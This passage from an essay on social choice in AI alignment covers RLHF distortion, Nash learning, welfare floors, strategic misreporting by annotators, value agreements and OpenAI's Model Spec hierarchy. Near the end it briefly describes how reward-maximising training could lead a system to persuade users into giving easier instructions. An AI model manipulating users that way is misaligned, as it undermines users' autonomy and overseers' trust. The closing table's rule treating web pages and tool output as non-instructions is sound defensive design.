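The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the model can produce. Suppose most comparisons involve response c, which the model almost never gives, so the scores of a and b mainly reflect how each does against c. Most people like c best and get a little from a and nothing from b, but a tiny minority gets a great deal from b. That minority can be just large enough for b to beat c slightly more often than a does. The reward model then scores b above a,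 and the language model, which can't move far towards c, gives b almost every time, even though a is far better on average. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the comparisons come from the original model's own responses, so the exponential result may not apply to developers who collect data that way.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

One alternative is to skip the single score and work with the comparisons directly. A majority preference can run in a circle, as it did when the three groups ranked the food dispatcher's policies in different orders, and no set of scores can represent a circle. A maximal lottery avoids having to break the circle by choosing at random, with carefully set probabilities. Let M(y, y′) be the share of people who prefer y to y′ minus the share who prefer y′ to y. A lottery p is maximal if no other lottery q beats it on average:

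E[M(y, y′)] ≥ 0, with y drawn from p and y′ drawn from q

In the dispatcher's circle, each policy beats one rival by two groups to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so the maximal lottery gives each a probability of 1/3. If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. In the medical example that response is X, whether or not Z is added.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rule suits language models, which already choose their responses at random. Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea to whole models, seeking one whose responses people would prefer at least half the time over those of any rival model. Developers approach this target by training the model against versions of itself, usually with a KL penalty to keep it close to the original.

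Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, whether or not the model has to stay close to the original. For large β, their bounds on distortion are:

| Method | No limit on moving from the original | Must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Between about β and β²/4 | At least exponential in β, and unlimited for some ways of choosing pairs |
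| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The bounds for standard training also apply to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

This is a strong argument for Nash learning when a developer knows little about the population and wants to avoid the worst outcomes. But Nash learning doesn't recover the missing information about how strongly people hold their preferences. If y wins 60 to 40, the maximal lottery picks y every time, even if y′ would do far more good. Borda count might have found a compromise between the two groups. Exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies still can. When the lottery does mix responses, two users who ask the same question may get conflicting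 answers, which is easier to accept for a poem than for medical advice.

### What a second comparison makes it possible to learn

Designers can reduce the problem during data collection by asking each person for more information. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response that gives everybody a utility of 2 and another that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The average is 2 in both cases, but the Nash product is higher for the equal response. If each annotator makes only one comparison, the data can't be used to distinguish a population that is indifferent between the two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views, so a designer can't use the data to avoid unequal outcomes.

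A second comparison by the same person helps distinguish disagreement from indifference because it shows whether that person chooses consistently. Suppose annotators choose between a detailed and a brief answer on two similar prompts, and they split 50–50 on each. If everyone who prefers detail on one prompt also prefers it on the other, the population contains two groups with opposing preferences. If half of those who chose detail on the first prompt choose the brief answer on the second, they may be indifferent.

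*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for people whose utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. One comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to learn how widely utilities vary. Two comparisons each from enough people let a developer recover the distribution of weights and then apply the Nash product or another rule that responds to inequality. A single graded comparison per person, in which they also report whether their preference is strong, can do the same.

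The claim that one comparison is enough for the average is compatible with the result from Gölz and colleagues because the two papers make different assumptions. Ge and colleagues give everyone's set of weights the same overall length, so nobody can care more than anyone else about responses in general. That rules out populations like the one in the impossibility proof, with a passionate minority and a nearly indifferent majority. As with the transplant study's averages, the choice of scale fixes the comparison between people in advance. Ge and colleagues also assume that the developer can generate pairs of responses that differ in any direction.

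A developer can use a second comparison only if the dataset records who made each one, and many datasets don't. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without this information, no estimator in a broad standard class can reliably measure how much people differ over two responses. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero et al., 2026) shows that several common measures of disagreement require knowing which of three options people like best. Keeping an anonymous label for each annotator and asking a few extra questions would cost little compared with training a model.

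### When the standard method is good enough

If all annotators share the same underlying scores and differ only by chance, the standard method works as intended. Procaccia and colleagues note that the fitted scores then approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. Pooling everyone's choices here averages out their mistakes, so there is no need to track who made which choice. Halpern and colleagues accept that the approach has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

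Moderate agreement also protects against some of the failures. In the medical example, adding one inferior copy of Y can make X lose only if fewer than two-thirds of annotators prefer X to Y. With eight copies that everyone ranks below Y, the threshold rises to 90%. A developer who removes most of the copies and has a clear majority on most prompts therefore faces little risk from this problem.

The distortion bounds describe the worst possible populations, and real users may produce much less distortion. A single score also lets a developer rank new responses and see how far apart they are. Even where people disagree, a developer who offers everyone the same assistant may want the broadly acceptable answers that Borda count tends to favour.

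These arguments are strongest for questions such as whether a summary is accurate, and weakest for contested moral and political ones. A dataset can contain both, and high average agreement may hide a few prompts on which people sharply disagree. To find these prompts, a developer can show the same pair of responses to several annotators and repeat the question on another day, as in the study of kidney patients. If annotators are each consistent but disagree with one another, the developer should choose an aggregation rule deliberately.

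## Protecting those who lose and preventing misreporting

Some stakeholders may do badly under any aggregation rule. A welfare floor limits how badly, because the system picks the option with the highest total utility only from those that give every person or group a minimum utility. But if the system learns utilities from what people report, a floor gives them a reason to exaggerate how badly an option treats them.

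### The price of a floor

With the food dispatcher's original utilities, floors have these effects:

| Floor for every group | Policies that meet it | Choice | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Shortest route | 18 |
| 3 | Need first, Rotation | Rotation | 17 |
| 4 | Need first | Need first | 15 |
| 5 | None | No choice | – |

Protecting those who lose lowers the total. A floor of 3 lowers it by 1 point and raises the remote charities' utility from 1 to 3. A floor of 4 lowers the total by 3 points and raises their utility to 7 rather than 4, because no policy gives them anything between 3 and 7. No policy meets a floor of 5, so the designer would need a fallback.

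The floor lowers the total by less if it applies to an average over several weeks. If the dispatcher alternates weekly between Shortest route and Need first, the three groups average 6.5, 4 and 6 points. This meets a floor of 4 with a total of 16.5, a loss of 1.5 points instead of 3. However, the remote charities still get only 1 point every other week.

When the dispatcher can alternate like this, each extra point for the remote charities lowers the other groups' combined utility by 1.5 points, so the total falls by half a point. This is why the three policies tied earlier when the remote charities' utility counted 1.5 times. A floor for the remote charities therefore has the same effect as adding 0.5 to their weight, except that the designer chooses the floor and the weight results from the calculation.

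### The impact vector

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to systems that make many decisions. It treats each decision, or query, as a choice between two options, and assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. Let α_z be the list of the first option's features minus the second's in query z, and let θ_n be the list of person n's weights. Person n then prefers the first option by θ_n · α_z, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results.

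If the system picks the first option with probability p_z, person n's welfare, compared with deciding every query by a coin toss, is:

U_n = average over queries of (p_z − ½) × (θ_n · α_z)

The person's weights are the same in every query, so they can come outside the average:

U_n = θ_n · ψ, where ψ = average over queries of (p_z − ½) × α_z

The system's impact vector, ψ, lists how much more of each feature the system delivers than coin tosses would. Everyone faces the same ψ and differs only in the weights they apply to it. Each person's welfare is therefore linear in ψ, so doubling ψ doubles everyone's gain or loss, and mixing two systems equally gives everyone the average of the two results.

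Suppose a dispatcher faces two equally common choices between a nearby and a remote charity. In choice 1, the nearby charity scores 4 points higher on speed and 2 lower on need. In choice 2, it scores 2 higher on speed and 4 lower on need. Two drivers care only about speed, with a weight of 2, and one remote charity cares only about need, with a weight of 1.

| How often the dispatcher picks the nearby charity | Impact (speed, need) | Each driver | Remote charity | Total |
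|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.5, −1.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| Always in choice 1, never in choice 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Always in choice 1, 25% of the time in choice 2 | 0.75, 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

Always picking the nearby charity gives the highest total but leaves the remote charity worse off than coin tosses would. If no one may score below 0, the last row is the best the dispatcher can do. Doubling the remote charity's weight gives the same result. In choice 2, if the dispatcher picks the nearby charity, the drivers gain 8 points in total and the remote charity loses 4. With double weight, that loss also counts as 8, so the options tie and the dispatcher can mix them.

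Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this in general. The best system that meets every floor maximises a sum in which person n's weight rises from w_n to w_n + η_n, where η_n is zero for anyone who would be above the floor anyway. η_n also equals the rate at which the total falls as the designer raises person n's floor, so the calculation shows whose further protection would reduce the total most.

A floor of 0 is always possible, because a system that tosses coins meets it. It also doesn't require comparing utility between people, since changing the units of someone's utility can't turn a loss into a gain. The same is true of a floor that limits each person's loss to, say, 5% of the most they could have gained. But doing no worse than a coin toss is a low standard, because a remote charity could meet it while its clients still went hungry.

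The same mathematics can express a weaker protection, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call public spirit. People accept a personal loss if the average gain is large enough, and a parameter γ between 0 and 1 sets how large:

(1 − γ) × personal loss ≤ γ × average gain

Suppose the food dispatcher already follows Rotation and considers switching to Shortest route. The remote charities would lose 2 points, while average utility would rise by a third of a point. The charities would accept the switch only if γ were at least 6/7, which would require the group that is already worst off to be very public-spirited.

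### Who lost in the tests

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to four sets of real choices: the repeated kidney questions described earlier, comparisons by 19 participants in the food donation study, trolley problems from the Moral Machine, and judgements of language-model responses by 2,387 annotators. They fitted each person's weights separately and calculated how each method would affect that person's welfare. They didn't train a chatbot for each method, so the results depend on the fitted weights.

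For the language-model responses, maximising total welfare, standard training on pooled labels, and a random dictatorship (which in effect lets a randomly drawn person decide) each left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would. Setting a floor on each annotator's welfare kept everyone at or above it but lowered average welfare, more so as the floor rose towards zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues plot this loss but do not state its size.

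Most of the loss from imposing floors came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet. Removing one of them from the data meant that person's floor no longer had to be met, and everyone else gained. This could tempt an operator to leave unusual people out of the consultation, which would leave them without a floor to protect them.

It is less certain which people make others worse off. When the researchers split each annotator's answers in half and estimated everyone's effect on everyone else from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39. The fitted weights also predicted only 74.5% of annotators' held-out choices. A floor applies to the utility the model estimates for each person, so someone whose weights are wrong may fall below it unnoticed.

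The assumption of linear utilities seems less worrying. Adding squared features clearly improved predictions only for the kidney choices. Even if the more complicated utilities were true, a system designed for linear utilities would lose at most 4% of the achievable total in any of the four datasets.

### Standard training as a randomly drawn labeller

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that standard training on pooled labels has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as answering each query by picking a labeller at random and copying that person's choice. If 70% of labellers prefer a brief answer to a question, the random procedure gives the brief answer 70% of the time.

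Like the proof about Borda scores, this one uses the fact that no small change can improve the best fit. At the best fit, the model's choice probabilities and the labellers' frequencies give the same average for every feature. The impact vector consists of these averages, so it is the same for the trained model and the random labeller. The model's probabilities may still differ from the labellers' frequencies on a particular query, as long as the differences cancel out across queries.

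The result requires the training queries to resemble those the system later receives, and the model to choose between two responses with the probabilities the fitted scores imply. Strong training can break the second condition by turning a 60–40 split into a 98% chance of the majority's answer, as in the earlier example. The minority then no longer gets the share of decisions that a random labeller would have given it.

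### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach is to train the language model directly for whichever group does worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences and fits a separate reward model to each group. Each round of training then finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward.

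They first used GPT-4 to simulate annotators and measured how well a single reward model predicts a minority's choices. The model predicted 70.4% of one group's choices when the two groups were the same size, but only 42.0%, which is worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times as large.

GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. In three pairs of groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 56% to 60% of comparisons by the second group's standards. A model trained on a single reward won about 45% when that group was a small minority, and 52% to 54% when the groups were equal. The equal-group result is the fairer comparison because MaxMin-RLHF also learned from equal groups. Measured against it, the improvement shrinks to between 2 and 8 points, on only 50 test prompts.

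The method works less well for small minorities, who may need it most. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of its experiments, in which a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. With less data, its separate reward model was too inaccurate to be a useful target. The paper's remedy is to learn from everyone's data which traits matter to people, and to use each group's own data only to weight those traits. This raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. A developer could also collect more answers from the minority. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes using an adjustable welfare formula to choose whose feedback to buy. At one extreme, the formula gives priority to whoever the model serves worst.

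Other methods don't need separate reward models. *RLHF* (2025), a survey, describes a version of direct preference optimisation that keeps raising the weight of the group whose choices the model predicts worst. This method is simple, but a group can be hard to predict because its members answer inconsistently, even if the model serves them well.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) instead gives different groups different answers. Its method keeps a set of answer probabilities for each group and blends them for people who belong to several. Given enough comparisons, it guarantees every group the best limit on distortion possible with one comparison per person. The paper tests the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, comparing what each group received with the best single mix of coffees for that group. For the worst-off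 group, the best mix was worth 1.08 times what the group received, compared with 1.28 times under Nash learning for the whole population. The figure was 1.12 when coffees were served at random, so the worst-off group fared better under random serving than under Nash learning.

A chatbot can avoid some conflicts by giving users different answers. Floors are more useful for the conflicts that remain, such as when two charities want the same crate from the food dispatcher.

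Claims about the worst-off group also need careful checking. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) points out that a worst-group score depends on which group happens to come last and on how many groups the researchers define. With many small groups, one will probably score badly by chance, and its score will probably improve in the next test whatever the developer does.

### How exaggeration pays

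Suppose the dispatcher asks each group to score the policies from 0 to 10 and follows the highest total. Honest scores select Shortest route. If the remote charities report 0 for Shortest route and 10 for Need first, instead of their honest scores of 1 and 7, the totals become 17 for Shortest route, 18 for Need first and 17 for Rotation. Need first wins, so the remote charities gain 6 points of real utility and the other groups together lose 9. If the other groups respond by each reporting 10 for Shortest route, 0 for Need first and 7 for Rotation, Shortest route wins again with 20, but the scores now provide little information about how much each group cares about the outcome.

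Protecting the worst off doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Under a floor of 3, the remote charities could claim that Rotation gives them only 2, which would leave Need first as the only permitted policy. Under maximin, the drivers could claim that Need first gives them 2, when it actually gives them 4. Rotation would then have the highest minimum, and the drivers would actually get 7.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that training methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, have the same weakness. In its examples, a labeller pretends to dislike a feature she doesn't care about, because the response she wants to defeat has a lot of it. The paper also gives a case in which one dishonest labeller reduces everyone's combined welfare almost to zero.

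Pooled training on noisy labels rewards a subtler exaggeration. Suppose a labeller slightly prefers brief answers and would pick them 60% of the time if she judged each pair afresh. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that she does better by picking them more often, and that however much she exaggerates, exaggerating a little more would help her. An and Du expect annotators to behave strategically once they understand how the system combines their answers. The danger is probably greatest when the annotators are stakeholders, since people labelling for a small fee have little reason to care which answer wins.

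One defence is to charge each group for the loss its report causes the others. The remote charities would then pay 9 points to gain 6, so they would have no reason to exaggerate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to use such payments in training, along with older schemes that pay people for honest opinions when nobody can check the right answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. For food charities they would also be unfair, because the neediest charities have the least money.

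### Rules under which honesty is best

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. One way to achieve this is to hold a separate vote on each query. Each person says only which of two options is better, so she can't exaggerate how much she cares. A vote for an option must never make the system less likely to choose it, a condition that majority voting meets. A person's welfare is a sum over queries, and her vote on each affects only that query, so she does best by voting honestly every time.

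The argument assumes that a stakeholder's preference in one query doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Food deliveries may break this assumption, since a charity that received a delivery yesterday may not want another today. It might then vote against a delivery it would like, in the hope of getting one later.

A random dictatorship draws one person by fixed chances and does what that person prefers. Each person does best by reporting honestly, because their report matters only if they are drawn, and then it decides the outcome. If the dispatcher's three groups have equal chances, Shortest route is chosen two-thirds of the time and Need first one-third. The expected total utility is 17, and the remote charities' expected utility is 3. Rotation is never chosen because no group ranks it first.

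Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can have the same expected effect as this lottery, or come as close to it as the designer likes. They also calculated how much of the highest achievable total it would lose in their four datasets, again measured from a coin toss:

| Choices | Total lost | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 percentage points |
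| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

They regard these losses as limited, though 42% seems a high price for honesty. The losses were larger where people were more evenly divided.

In the worst case, a random dictatorship achieves almost none of the possible welfare. Suppose 99 people each gain 1 point from option X, and one person gains 10,000 from option Y. Choosing Y would yield 10,000 points, but the lottery picks it only 1% of the time, so the expected total is about 198. When Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a coin toss, the lottery can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the achievable gain.

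The lottery can lose just as much value by passing over a compromise. Suppose each of 100 people has a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and nothing to anyone else, and they all value a shared second choice at 0.99. The second choice is worth 99 in total, but the lottery always picks someone's favourite, which is worth 1 in total.

Other strategyproof methods can't avoid this kind of loss. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof training method sometimes achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible total. They rely on a 1970s theorem by Allan Gibbard, which limits strategyproof rules to choosing a dictator, choosing between two options fixed in advance, or drawing one of these procedures by lottery. A random dictatorship with equal chances still guarantees 1/k of the best possible total if no utility is negative, because each person has a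 1/k chance of getting a favourite option.

### Training on the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept a weaker guarantee, that labellers can gain only a little by lying. Their method estimates the weight each labeller puts on each feature of a response, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then takes the median weight across labellers for each feature and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case this uncertainty allows.

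The median resists exaggeration. If five labellers' weights on detail are −1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the median is 0.5, and it stays there even if the last labeller reports 100 instead of 1. The guarantee against misreporting holds only if the system can vary each feature independently. If more detailed answers were always less polite, a labeller might misreport her view of detail to get more polite answers.

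Because the method only estimates people's weights, labellers still have a small incentive to lie. The upper bound on what a labeller can gain by lying is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. Part of the upper bound on lost welfare grows with the number of labellers, because more estimates can be wrong. If the number of labellers doubles, keeping that part from growing takes four times as many comparisons from each labeller, or eight times as many in total.

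The median can also disadvantage minorities. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the median approaches the average as the number of labellers grows, but this is true only if people's weights are spread evenly around the average. If 90% of people put no weight on a feature and 10% put a great deal on it, the median stays at zero however many people the developer asks. The median's insensitivity to extreme values limits the influence of honest minorities as well as liars, so a designer who uses it may also need a floor.

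### Floors, rights and who sets them

A floor is firmer than an ordinary weight because no increase in the total can justify breaking it, but it still allows things that an absolute right would forbid. In the impact-vector method, a floor applies to a person's average over all queries, so many small gains can offset one terrible loss. A dispatcher could give a driver short routes for months and then send her down a flooded road without her average falling below the floor. If she had a right not to face that danger, the system would exclude the route before scoring any options.

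Like the duties discussed earlier, rights can conflict with one another and do little against slow neglect. It seems sensible to keep a short list of rights against acts that people can recognise in advance, such as knowingly endangering a driver, and to use floors for harm that builds up over many decisions.

Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, and they leave open who that should be. They add that developers already make similar choices implicitly when they decide who labels the data. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that researchers seldom explain whether annotators are extending the designers' own preferences to new cases, providing evidence, or exercising authority of their own. Only the last role would entitle annotators to set a floor for other people.

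The dispatcher's operator might prefer a low floor and the remote charities a high one, so neither should decide alone. A council that includes both, and the people who eat the food, could review the trade-offs of each level before choosing. It could set the floor in kilograms of food per client, the measure suggested earlier for maximin, but an auditor would still have to check that no charity overstated its number of clients.

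## When stakeholders reject a common utility

Rules such as the utilitarian sum assume that stakeholders will let a designer put their interests into one calculation, but some may refuse. A remote charity might say that no saving in drivers' time could make up for a week without food, or that nobody has the standing to decide how much its clients' hunger counts. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think such refusals are often justified. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which treats preferences as an adequate record of people's values and tries to satisfy a person's preferences, or some combination of a group's.

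### The case against merging

A preference shows which option someone ranks higher, but not why. Suppose two charities both prefer Need first. One thinks the hungriest people should eat first, while the other expects a factory closure to make its own district the neediest. If the factory stays open, only the first charity will still prefer Need first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values such as honesty or fairness, so a system that learns only the preferences has a poor basis for extending them to new cases.

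Some values may also be incomparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet not be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher income in the second country would make her prefer it, but it may well not. They call this a preferential gap and cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people.

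Training data usually hide such gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that annotators generally have to pick one of two options and can't answer that they are incomparable. A perfectly rational annotator may then appear to choose carelessly. Direct preference optimisation doesn't avoid the problem because, as Smart and colleagues note, it still learns from preference data.

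A survey can get clear answers to the wrong question. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that could reproduce copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their combined answers measure enjoyment, not whether the model should copy the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto here. When annotators rate harmful language, they would also consider giving more weight to the people it targets, because a majority of annotators may not notice the harm.

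Their alternative is to give each system standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. An assistant should help its user, refuse to harm others, and leave hard personal choices to the user. They observe that training on human feedback often works this way already, since annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they like it.

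Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to negotiate these standards. This makes their view contractualist, meaning the standards get their authority from fair agreement. For the food dispatcher, the stakeholders might agree that no charity should wait more than two weeks for a delivery and no driver should work more than nine hours a day. They could accept both limits without agreeing on how many hours of driving equal a missed delivery.

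### The utility theorist's replies

The two limits will sometimes conflict. If a remote charity has waited two weeks and the only available driver has already worked nine hours, the dispatcher must break one limit, and its choice is a trade-off. If its trade-offs are complete and meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions, a utility function can represent them. The utility theorist can therefore say that the negotiated standards already contain a utility function, and that writing it down would at least let stakeholders inspect it.

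This is correct, but the theorem doesn't show that the function adds up stakeholders' welfare, or that a designer should write the function before agreeing on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a utility function can describe many kinds of behaviour, including doing nothing. And if the stakeholders make one limit absolute, their standards may violate continuity, as the earlier bans on lying and unsafe outcomes did.

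Another reply is that incomplete preferences are irrational because they leave people open to exploitation. Suppose a council of charities can't rank Shortest route against Need first, and that adding fresh milk to the Need first deliveries doesn't change this. The council starts with Need first and milk. A supplier offers Shortest route in exchange, and the council accepts because it doesn't prefer what it has. The supplier then offers Need first without milk, and the council accepts again, which leaves it with a worse version of the plan it started with.

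Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an answer from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The council can avoid the trap by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. It could still accept Shortest route, but it would then refuse Need first without milk. This seems a reasonable defence, though it works only if the council remembers its past choices.

A utility theorist can also accept the gaps and represent them with several utility functions. Suppose the stakeholders accept the earlier scores for efficiency and equity but won't name a single weight for efficiency, agreeing only that anything from 0.3 to 0.6 is reasonable. Rotation scores higher than Shortest route throughout that range, so the dispatcher can reject Shortest route. Need first scores higher than Rotation when the weight is below about 0.43 and lower when it is above, so those two remain unranked.

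Finally, people's inconsistent choices may be a reason to rely more on the theory. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that a system that copies someone's circular preferences copies her mistake and doesn't serve her interests. It also argues that broad agreement is easier to reach on general conditions such as transitivity. That may be true, but those conditions do little to determine which preferences are worth satisfying, and the council can't use them to decide whether to feed the remote charities first.

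The critics seem right that stakeholders need a reason to accept a common scale, and that the mathematics doesn't provide one. But a dispatcher without a common scale still has to decide where to send its vans. The remaining disagreement is about who makes the trade-offs and how.

### Several agreements instead of one

When the dispatcher's three groups merged their value systems earlier, every group had to accept the result. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, let people form several groups, each with its own agreement. Each person provides a value system and states how far an agreement may depart from it. There is one limit for the scores that show how well each option serves each value, and another for the weights on the values. The method then works as follows:

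1. It links two people if the distance between them is less than the smaller of their two limits, for both scores and weights.
2. Each person's position moves a little towards those of the people they are linked to, while a weaker pull draws it back towards their original view.
3. The method checks the distances again, drops links that have become too long and adds any new ones that qualify.
4. It repeats these steps until everyone in each linked group shares one position.

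The result for each group is the position that maximises the sum of its members' utilities. For weights, person i's utility is:

u_i(x) = −Σ_v [(x_v − w_i(v)) / (1 − w_i(v))]²

Here w_i(v) is the weight person i gives to value v, and x_v is that value's weight in the proposed agreement. The utility is highest when the agreement matches the person's own weights, and it falls fastest when the agreement departs from those weights on the values they care about most.

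In the dispatcher's case, the nearby charities and drivers give efficiency a weight of 0.8, and the remote charities give it 0.2. If everyone's limit, measured on that weight alone, is above 0.6, they all agree on a weight of 0.6, which selects Rotation. If the remote charities' limit is 0.3, they form a separate group. One group's agreement then selects Shortest route, and the other's selects Need first.

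The formula favors stakeholders with strong views. If one charity gives efficiency a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, they agree on about 0.87, well above the midpoint of 0.7. A charity that expected this would have a reason to exaggerate its preference.

The limits also protect people less than they appear to, because a link depends on how close two people's positions are now, regardless of how far each has moved from where they started. Suppose four charities give efficiency weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and each has a limit of 0.25. Each is close enough to the next to form a link, so all four can end up at 0.5. The first and last would then have moved by 0.3, more than the 0.25 they said they would accept.

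Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the Dutch energy consultation and the European Values Study, the two surveys that Lera-Leri and colleagues had used for single agreements. They had data on 876 people and 36 countries. The participants had never said how far they would concede, so the researchers set the limits themselves, based on the distances between participants:

| Limit for everyone | Groups in the energy consultation | Groups in the European Values Study |
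|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of the distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | Not tested |

In the energy consultation, the strictest limits produced one large group and left many people ungrouped. The researchers preferred the eight-group version, in which the average distance between members' weights was 0.08, compared with 0.25 when everyone was in one group. One of the eight groups ranked becoming the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands the best policy, and another ranked it the worst. The European countries split into a mainly western group that leaned towards permissiveness and a mainly eastern one, which also included Italy and Portugal, that leaned towards religiosity.

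In both surveys, the smaller groups' agreements were generally closer to people's own value systems than a single agreement was. This is partly automatic, since the fit would be perfect if everyone formed a group of one. The results are good evidence that a single agreement hides large differences, but they can't show how many agreements a society should have.

Several agreements can resolve a conflict if each group can act on its own. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could propose different policies in different areas. But it can't become the national energy provider for one group and not for another, so whatever procedure chooses between the groups has to settle that conflict. If people set their own limits, they can each refuse to join an agreement, but whoever chooses between the agreements has more power. In these tests, the researchers had more power because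 they set the limits.

### Separate or steerable models

A developer can go further and let each user have a differently adjusted model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see little loss in this when a system hardly affects anyone but its user. Two people who want different advice about spending their own savings don't need to agree on a common adviser.

One model can serve many users if they can steer it. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, do this by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Their program selects the six values most relevant to a question from a list of 31. For each value, it adds a direction associated with that value to the activations:

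new activation = h + λ × v

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction and λ sets the strength. This produces one answer for each value. A second model can summarise all the answers, pick the one that reflects the value a user asked for, or combine them to match the spread of opinion in a population.

On health questions, the method raised the share of relevant values covered in ChatGPT's summaries from 27% to 39%. No method tested exceeded 45% with any model. The steering used small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

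Users can also steer a model with ordinary instructions. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to support or reject 32 values, either slightly or strongly. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their answers a great deal, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 hardly changed theirs, even when told to strongly reject a value such as benevolence. A user's control therefore depends on the model, and ultimately on how its developer trained it.

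When Kim and colleagues set targets for five values at once, the one with the strongest positive target dominated. Targets to reject other values mostly weakened those values without reversing them. So even a user's own model combines her values by a hidden rule, which she might not have chosen.

Kim and colleagues also built value profiles of demographic groups from 5% of the data in an opinion survey. Given these profiles, three models predicted each group's most common answers about 2 to 5 percentage points more accurately than when given only the group's identity, but average accuracy stayed just below 60%. A model adjusted to a group's profile could still wrongly predict many of the group's views, and a designer could learn even less from it about individual members.

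Separate models don't help when one decision binds everyone. If every food charity had its own assistant, each assistant could produce a good argument for sending the same crate to its charity, and the dispatcher would still have to choose. The outcome might also come to depend on which charity can afford the best assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement is more dangerous when systems seriously harm others, because it can lead to destructive conflict or exploitation. For those cases they look to shared rules, such as minimum safety standards.

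Steering gives users some control over the answers they receive, but a system can also influence what its users want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI, so we can't tell from satisfied preferences alone whether a system respects people or has changed what they ask for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how training could encourage a system to change what users ask for. If its reward depends on its current instructions and it tries to maximise total reward over time, it gains by persuading the user to give it easier instructions. They suggest building systems that rank outcomes only under a given sequence of instructions and have no preference between sequences, but they say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

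### Written principles with an order of authority

Companies that serve millions of users can't negotiate each conflict separately. OpenAI and Anthropic instead publish principles that they use to train their models.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns each instruction a level of authority. An instruction gives way to any conflicting instruction at a higher level. The version of October 2025 has this order, from highest to lowest:

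| Level | Source of the instruction | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody, within a conversation |
| System | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Developer | The business that builds a product on the model | OpenAI |
| User | The person using the product | OpenAI or the business |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults for matters such as style | The business or the user, even by implication |
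| No authority | Quoted text, web pages and the output of other software | Ignored as instructions unless a higher level says otherwise |

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe later updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither description mentions a change to this order.

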